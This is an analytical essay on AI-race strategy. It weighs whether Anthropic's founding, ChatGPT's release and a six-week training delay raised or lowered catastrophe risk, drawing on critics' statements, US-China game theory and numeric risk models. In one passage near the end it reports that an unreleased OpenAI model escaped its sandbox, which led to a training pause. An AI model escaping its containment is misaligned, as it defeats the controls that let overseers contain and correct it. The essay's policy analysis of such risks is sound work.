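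The draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 damaged this record. It contained some stronger rules but would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company doesn't circulate a bill unless it would accept its contents.

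Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Critics would see this as a much better position. It also suggests that they can change Anthropic's position through public criticism, without working there or buying its products.

### The case against, and the defenders' replies

In November 2026, when Anthropic was about to go public, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using safety as a brand to win over investors, employees and the public. The other main attacks that autumn came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Yoshua Bengio, who in October called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier companies.

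| Charge | Reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but races to build it first (the statement) | Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants a law that limits the speed of self-improvement at every company, including his own |
| It has quietly weakened its safety pledges (the statement) | Amodei says it needed the flexibility; Karnofsky would judge a company by its whole record |
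| It has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests (the statement) | Amodei cites SB 53, admits that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, and opposes broadly overriding state laws |
| Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is acting responsibly (Coxon) | Hubinger, who shares Coxon's fears, thinks Anthropic is trying its best |
| People who put safety first should leave frontier companies (Bengio) | Alexander thinks that if the race continues, careful companies will need good alignment teams |

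The statement has an unusually broad set of signatories. Holly Elmore and Joep Meindertsma campaign for a pause in AI development, while Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of speeding it up. Igor Babuschkin co-founded a competitor, xAI. They can't all want the same thing from Anthropic, and their main common ground is the belief that its reputation is undeserved.

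That belief is compatible with the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. The signatories judge Anthropic by whether it is safe, and they don't name a safer frontier developer. Amodei's defenders compare it with whoever would take its place. Both sides could be right, since the most careful developer could still be unsafe. The complaint about branding would still matter, because people who believe a company is safe may stop asking for laws to restrain it.

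Coxon's charge is harder to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television in September whether he believed AI could kill everyone. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei instead brought up Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. So8res is Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, so he isn't a neutral reporter. Still, Coxon is a better authority than Amodei on what Coxon meant.

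Soares argues that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, because they would do it more safely than others, has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason can be right. This duty is a good standard, because Anthropic could meet it without dropping out of the race. Eleven days later Amodei published an essay outlining a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs and set speed limits on self-improvement. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but disagrees with Amodei's suggestion that the right choices could make the risk very small without much international cooperation.

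Bengio's advice raises the question of whether careful people should take part at all. As an illustration, the commenter who described Anthropic's staff changes supposed that things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic built superintelligence and 60% of the time if anyone else did. On those numbers, stopping alone looks unwise, because a developer twice as likely to cause a disaster would build it instead.

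That conclusion also depends on how likely Anthropic is to win if it stays in the race, and how likely its withdrawal is to persuade others to stop. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning. If it stays in, the average risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%. If it stops and nobody follows, the risk is 40%. Suppose also that a joint slowdown set off by its withdrawal would lower the risk to 10%. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of that slowdown is above 8/30, or about 27%.

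Now suppose that Bengio is right that no company is ready to build AI safely, so that the risk with Anthropic in front is 35% instead of 20%. Staying in the race now gives an average risk of 38%, and stopping is better if it has even a 7% chance of setting off the joint slowdown. Much of the dispute about whether careful people should leave therefore comes down to how much safer Anthropic really is. Karnofsky and Bengio could agree that a withdrawal would probably fail to stop anyone else and still disagree about whether it was worth trying. (In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowers the risk even if no rival follows, which would make the case for stopping stronger.)

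The calculation is different for an individual employee, because one resignation doesn't remove the company from the race. Alexander worries that if only the careful people leave, Anthropic will still be racing but will be worse at using its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that the race may have continued in many of the futures where humanity survives, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But Mowshowitz thinks that people who resign and say why do obvious good by raising the alarm, and that this probably helps more than it hurts even if there is never a global pause. On that view, Coxon's resignation was useful because it was public, and a safety researcher who leaves quietly achieves much less.

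### The United States and China

The same argument about leadership applies to countries. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If American companies are 6–12 months ahead of China, they could also, in principle, all slow down together for most of that period without falling behind. Alexander's plan relies on American companies sharing such a lead.

The main danger is that trying to stay ahead makes China hurry. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the view that a country should race because whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else. On that view, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

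Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is more dangerous than this suggests, even for the likely winner. For example, a country that expects its rival to gain total dominance has a reason to attack first. They also argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race. This can reverse the conclusion even with the original payoffs. Suppose China had a 90% chance of racing if the United States raced, but only a 20% chance if the United States held back. Racing would then give the United States an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 points, and holding back would give it 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the exact totals mean little, but the example shows that the better choice depends on how China would respond.

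If China would race regardless, holding back is a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they doubt that anyone can be certain of this, and they think diplomacy and deterrence can change what the opponent does.

An American lead would still be useful on either view, because the United States could test whether China would hold back with less risk of falling behind. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead could provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would start again and go as slowly as they could without losing. A country with a six-month lead can pause for two or three months and still be ahead if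 the attempt fails, while a country level with its rival would fall behind.

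## Combining the three estimates into one verdict

According to Amodei, Anthropic's founders thought the company's existence could lower the overall risk from AI. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving Anthropic after almost two years, partly because Zarkesh "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". The founders and Zarkesh are both comparing total risk with the company to total risk without it. To make that comparison, we need to combine the date, pressure and leadership effects.

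### Total risk

Suppose that only two developers could be in front when someone builds the most dangerous systems, and that one is more careful than the other. Let L be the chance that the careful one leads, D the date and P the pressure. The risk of catastrophe is C(D, P) if the careful developer leads and U(D, P) if the other one does. Total risk is then

R = L × C(D, P) + (1 − L) × U(D, P)

With more developers, there is one term for each. The verdict on an act is R with the act minus R without it.

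It would be convenient to estimate the three effects separately and add them up, but that only works approximately. A careful leader is worth U − C, and this difference can shrink when pressure makes everyone cut corners. Time is also worth more to a developer that uses it for safety. Here are some invented risks:

| | Careful developer leads | Other developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, original date | 10% | 20% |
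| High pressure, original date | 18% | 24% |
| High pressure, two months earlier | 20% | 24.5% |

Each lost month adds one percentage point of risk if the careful developer leads, but only a quarter of a point if the other developer does.

Suppose the less careful developer would certainly have led, under low pressure, so the risk was 20%. Some founders start a more careful company, which has an even chance of leading but raises the pressure and brings the date two months closer. If we compare each change with the original world, the earlier date adds 0.5 points, the pressure adds 4, and the better chance of a careful leader removes half of the ten-point gap, or 5. The sum is −0.5 points, so the founders seem to have done a little good.

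In fact, the risk is now the average of 20% and 24.5%, which is 22.25%, so the founders have added 2.25 points. The sum was wrong because it assumed that a careful leader lowers the risk by ten points, which was true only under low pressure and with two more months to prepare. Under the conditions the founders created, a careful leader lowers the risk by 4.5 points, and an even chance of one lowers it by 2.25.

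We can avoid this mistake by making the changes one at a time and starting each step where the last one ended. Changing the date, then the pressure and then the leader takes the risk from 20% to 20.5%, then 24.5%, then 22.25%. A different order would give steps of different sizes, as it did for the two forces in Gan's model, but the total change would be the same.

For small acts, adding the separate effects is accurate enough. If each change were a tenth as large, the sum would be −0.05 points and the correct answer would be −0.02. The error comes from multiplying effects together, so it becomes a hundred times smaller when each effect is ten times smaller. We can therefore add up the effects of one hire or one grant, but not those of founding a company.

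Zarkesh gives a reason to think C itself can rise. People who believe their company is more careful than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify compromising on safety to do so. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to justify any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. If this is right, believing that a company is more careful can make it less careful, which reduces the value of its lead.

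### Founding a third developer

Gan's model of the takeoff period gives a 53% chance of catastrophe when two developers race and 75% when three do. If one of the three restrains itself almost completely, the chance is 57%. Gan doesn't use these figures to judge the founding of a company, but they suggest that adding such a restrained developer to a two-way race seems to raise the risk from 53% to 57%. If it instead takes the place of a less careful third developer, the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

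The second comparison is sound because both cases have three developers. The first is unsound because Gan's main version attributes half of the danger to each developer when there are two, but only one third when there are three. The same company moving at the same speed therefore counts as less dangerous once another developer appears.

For a fair comparison, each developer's danger should stay at a third of the three-developer total. Under Gan's equilibrium condition for this version, two developers keep speeding up until another month would remove 7.5% of cumulative hazard, instead of 5.0%, because each adds less danger by hurrying. Solving Gan's equations with that threshold gives a research share of about 34% and a 56% chance of catastrophe.

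A completely restrained third developer therefore raises the risk from 56% to 57%, not from 53%. Most of the apparent harm came from changing how the model divides the danger. The smaller increase also makes more sense, since two companies racing each other have little reason to react to a third that is far behind. The two companies use 34% of their computing power for capability research without the third developer and 35% with it.

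The result changes a great deal if the new company restrains itself less:

| New company's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Change if there would have been only two developers | Change if it replaces a racing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 57% | +1 point | −18 points |
| 5% | 65% | +9 points | −10 points |
| 10% | 68% | +12 points | −7 points |
| 50% (racing) | 75% | +19 points | No change |

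Anthropic's history, as Zarkesh describes it, resembles a move down this table. The company was at first unsure whether to do capability research, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable.

Anthropic's defenders could object that the last row treats all racing developers as equally dangerous. But if the new company raced and its own AI were perfectly safe, the other two would still speed up, from 34% to 50%, and the danger from them alone would be 60%. That is lower than 75%, but higher than the 56% without the new company. In this model, the safety of a racing company's own AI doesn't make up for the company's effect on its rivals.

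The same calculation divides the 19 points of harm from an ordinary racing newcomer. About 4 come from the older developers hurrying, which is a date effect. The other 15 come from having one more company that could lose control of its AI. Those 15 points need a separate entry because they aren't a date, pressure or leadership effect.

### Would another company have entered?

A founder can't be sure which of the last two columns applies. A company that restrains itself completely could add 1 point or remove 18, so founding it is worthwhile if its chance of replacing a racing developer is above about 5%. A company that puts 10% of its computing power into capability research could add 12 points or remove 7, so it needs a chance above 63%. If the company races like everyone else, founding it isn't worthwhile at any probability, unless it is safer than the developer it replaces or does good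 in some other way.

A careful company replaces a less careful one only if its founders keep that company out, for example by hiring the people or winning the investment that the other company needed. This is a demanding condition, and it isn't met just because the less careful company would have entered anyway. If both enter, the careful company becomes a fourth developer, and the risk is about 75% even if it shows complete restraint.

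Meta and xAI both went on to compete with Anthropic, so Anthropic's founding did not obviously keep any company out. It may have kept out one we never heard of, but anyone who claims the 18-point benefit should say which company that might have been and what it lacked.

### How much influence would make up for the harm?

The calculation so far leaves out most of what Anthropic's founders hoped to achieve. In Gan's main model, developers don't share their safety research, so a new company's findings help nobody else. The new company also can't persuade rivals to adopt better practices or help to get a law passed. It brings its own computing power and takes nothing from existing companies, whereas Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and may have slowed it down. The model begins at takeoff, so it also leaves out any investment that Anthropic's founding attracted in the years before.

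We can't measure all of this influence, but we can calculate how much would be needed to break even if there would otherwise have been only two developers. Cumulative hazard is about 0.810 with two developers and 0.836 when a restrained third joins them. The new company breaks even if it makes its rivals about 3% less dangerous, or persuades both to take about two weeks longer over the takeoff. (The unadjusted comparison, from 53% to 57%, would have required a cut of between 10% and 11%.)

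That standard is easy to meet, and even a critical source like CA23 says Anthropic has probably improved some rivals' practices. But a company that restrained itself this much would have only about a 1% chance of winning the commercial prize. It would probably have fewer customers and recruits than Anthropic, and Amodei argues that a company influences its rivals more when it leads.

A company that races has more influence but also more harm to make up for. With three racing developers, cumulative hazard is 1.386, so the newcomer would have to reduce the danger from all three, including itself, by about 42%. It could do this by getting everyone to slow down enough that the takeoff lasts about 27 months instead of 18.

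The new company could also help to pass a law that limits the speed of AI development. Suppose nobody would have limited it without the company. Gan's best common rule with a delay of at most 12 months leaves a 47% risk, and a racing company would have to raise the chance of such a rule by roughly 70 percentage points to break even. For the rule that lowers the risk to 6%, it would need about 28 points. Laws that require companies to publish their safety plans, such as California's SB 53, don't count towards these figures because they don't limit speed, though they might reduce the danger in other ways.

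Any racing that Anthropic provokes, as Mowshowitz thinks it does, has to be subtracted from its influence. Gan's scenario is also very pessimistic, so the figures are more useful for comparing strategies than for estimating what Anthropic has done. On these figures, founding a third company seems easy to justify if it will hold back, but hard to justify if it will race, unless it has an unusually large influence on everyone else.

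### Three acts compared

This table brings together the evidence on three of the disputed acts. The confidence ratings apply to the direction of each effect, and a blank cell means the evidence doesn't support an entry.

| Act | Effect | Direction | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Date of AGI | Earlier | 1–4 weeks (Christiano) or 8–16 weeks (Habryka) | High |
| | Pressure | Up | Began about 3½ months sooner | High |
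| | Leadership | | | |
| Anthropic's founding | Date of transformative AI | Earlier | | Medium |
| | Pressure | Up | | Medium |
| | Leadership | Towards Anthropic | | High |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Date of dangerous capabilities | Later | 2–3 days | Medium |
| | Pressure | Down | | Low |
| | Leadership | Away from Anthropic | 0.1–2 percentage points | Medium |

The three and a half months are the time between ChatGPT and GPT-4, which might have alarmed Google just as much.

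ChatGPT's leadership effect is blank because it could have gone either way. The product made OpenAI famous, but it also drew Google and Microsoft further into the race. Habryka thought these companies as a whole were much less careful than the existing leaders of AI laboratories, who had kept a lot of independence. He also expected regulation to be harder to pass once both companies were committed to AI. Another participant in that discussion replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors more, and that sudden breakthroughs might increase public support for regulation.

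Some figures could fill the blank cells for Anthropic's founding, but they measure other things. The critic's estimate of three to five months covered only nine months of Anthropic's existence. Gan's figure of almost ten months is the difference between having two developers and having three in an invented takeoff. The leadership effect is certainly positive, because a company that doesn't exist can't lead, but nobody knows how likely Anthropic is to be in front when it matters most.

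The six-week delay has the best estimate of a date effect. Lifland estimates that it bought two or three days, which is less than 1% of a year. Amodei wants far more time than that. Gould and Bostock recall his argument, in his first essay on pacing, that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

The range for its leadership effect comes from applying Gan's formula for the chance of winning the prize to three evenly matched companies. If Anthropic loses a full six weeks, its chance falls from 33.3% to about 31%. If it loses only two or three days of research, its chance falls by about 0.1 percentage points. Against China, the delay may hurt Anthropic even less than these figures suggest. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies are starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it much harder for them to train models on the outputs of American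 models.

The pressure effect is the hardest of the three to judge. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already slowed down for its own reasons, so Anthropic's example may not explain the essay. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

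Lotz adds that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Each may find this easier to accept when the other is slowing down too. That is a reason to expect less pressure, but there is no sign yet that a rival has postponed anything because Anthropic did.

### A verdict on the six-week delay

Of the three acts, only the delay has enough figures for a rough total. Suppose that a month is worth one percentage point of risk and that pressure doesn't change. Suppose also, as the commenter who thinks Chinese companies are falling behind did for illustration, that the risk is 20% if Anthropic builds superintelligence and 40% if anyone else does. The delay is small enough for simple addition:

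| | Anthropic loses two or three days | Anthropic loses six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Later date | −0.08 points | −0.08 points |
| Lower chance that Anthropic leads | +0.03 points | +0.46 points |
| Total | −0.05 points | +0.38 points |

Whether the delay looks good or bad therefore depends on how much ground Anthropic really lost. But this total leaves out the delay's intended benefit, which was better alignment of the next model and better security around it. That benefit matters mainly in the 31% of cases where Anthropic leads. To make up for 0.38 points overall, the work done during the delay would have to lower the risk in those cases by 0.38 / 0.31, or about 1.2 points, from 20% to just under 19%. That is a small reduction for six weeks of work on these problems, so on these assumptions the delay was probably worthwhile even in the worse case.

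Someone who trusted Anthropic more would find the delay harder to justify. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post guesses that Amodei puts the risk very low, possibly under 1%, if his company gets there first with him in charge. At 1% instead of 20%, losing six weeks of ground would add about 0.9 points of risk, and better alignment at Anthropic could hardly offset that because there would be so little risk to remove. This illustrates Zarkesh's worry that the safer people think their own company is, the less sense it makes for them to slow it down. Amodei delayed the training run anyway, which suggests that he is less confident than the commenter guesses, or that he didn't expect to lose much ground.

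### Errors to look for

People who judge the movement's record often make one of the following errors. The quoted sentences are invented.

- They offer a date estimate as the total. "ChatGPT brought AGI only two weeks closer, so releasing it did almost no harm." This leaves out pressure and leadership. It would be better to say: "ChatGPT brought AGI about two weeks closer. It also made Google more willing to take risks, and nobody has measured how much harm that did."
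- They assume a leadership benefit because the founders meant well. "Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so we are safer with Anthropic in front." Good intentions in 2021 are weak evidence of what a company will do under much greater pressure. A claim that one could check is: "We are safer with Anthropic in front if it takes precautions that the next company would skip, even when they could cost it the lead."
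- They count one effect under two names. "The new company brought AI two months closer, and by fuelling the race it also cost us two months of safety research." The lost research is the harm done by the earlier date, so it isn't a second effect. A correct version might be: "By fuelling the race, the new company brought AI two months closer. Its rivals also test their finished models for three weeks less."
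- They choose the counterfactual after the conclusion. "Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had no serious rival and could have taken its time, and Google would have reached dangerous AI first and handled it better." The first half is true only if Google is weak, and the second only if it is strong. An honest critic would give each possibility a probability before estimating any harm: "Without Anthropic, there is a 30% chance that OpenAI would have been comfortably ahead and a 70% chance that it would have been racing Google. I have worked out the harm in each case and taken the weighted average."
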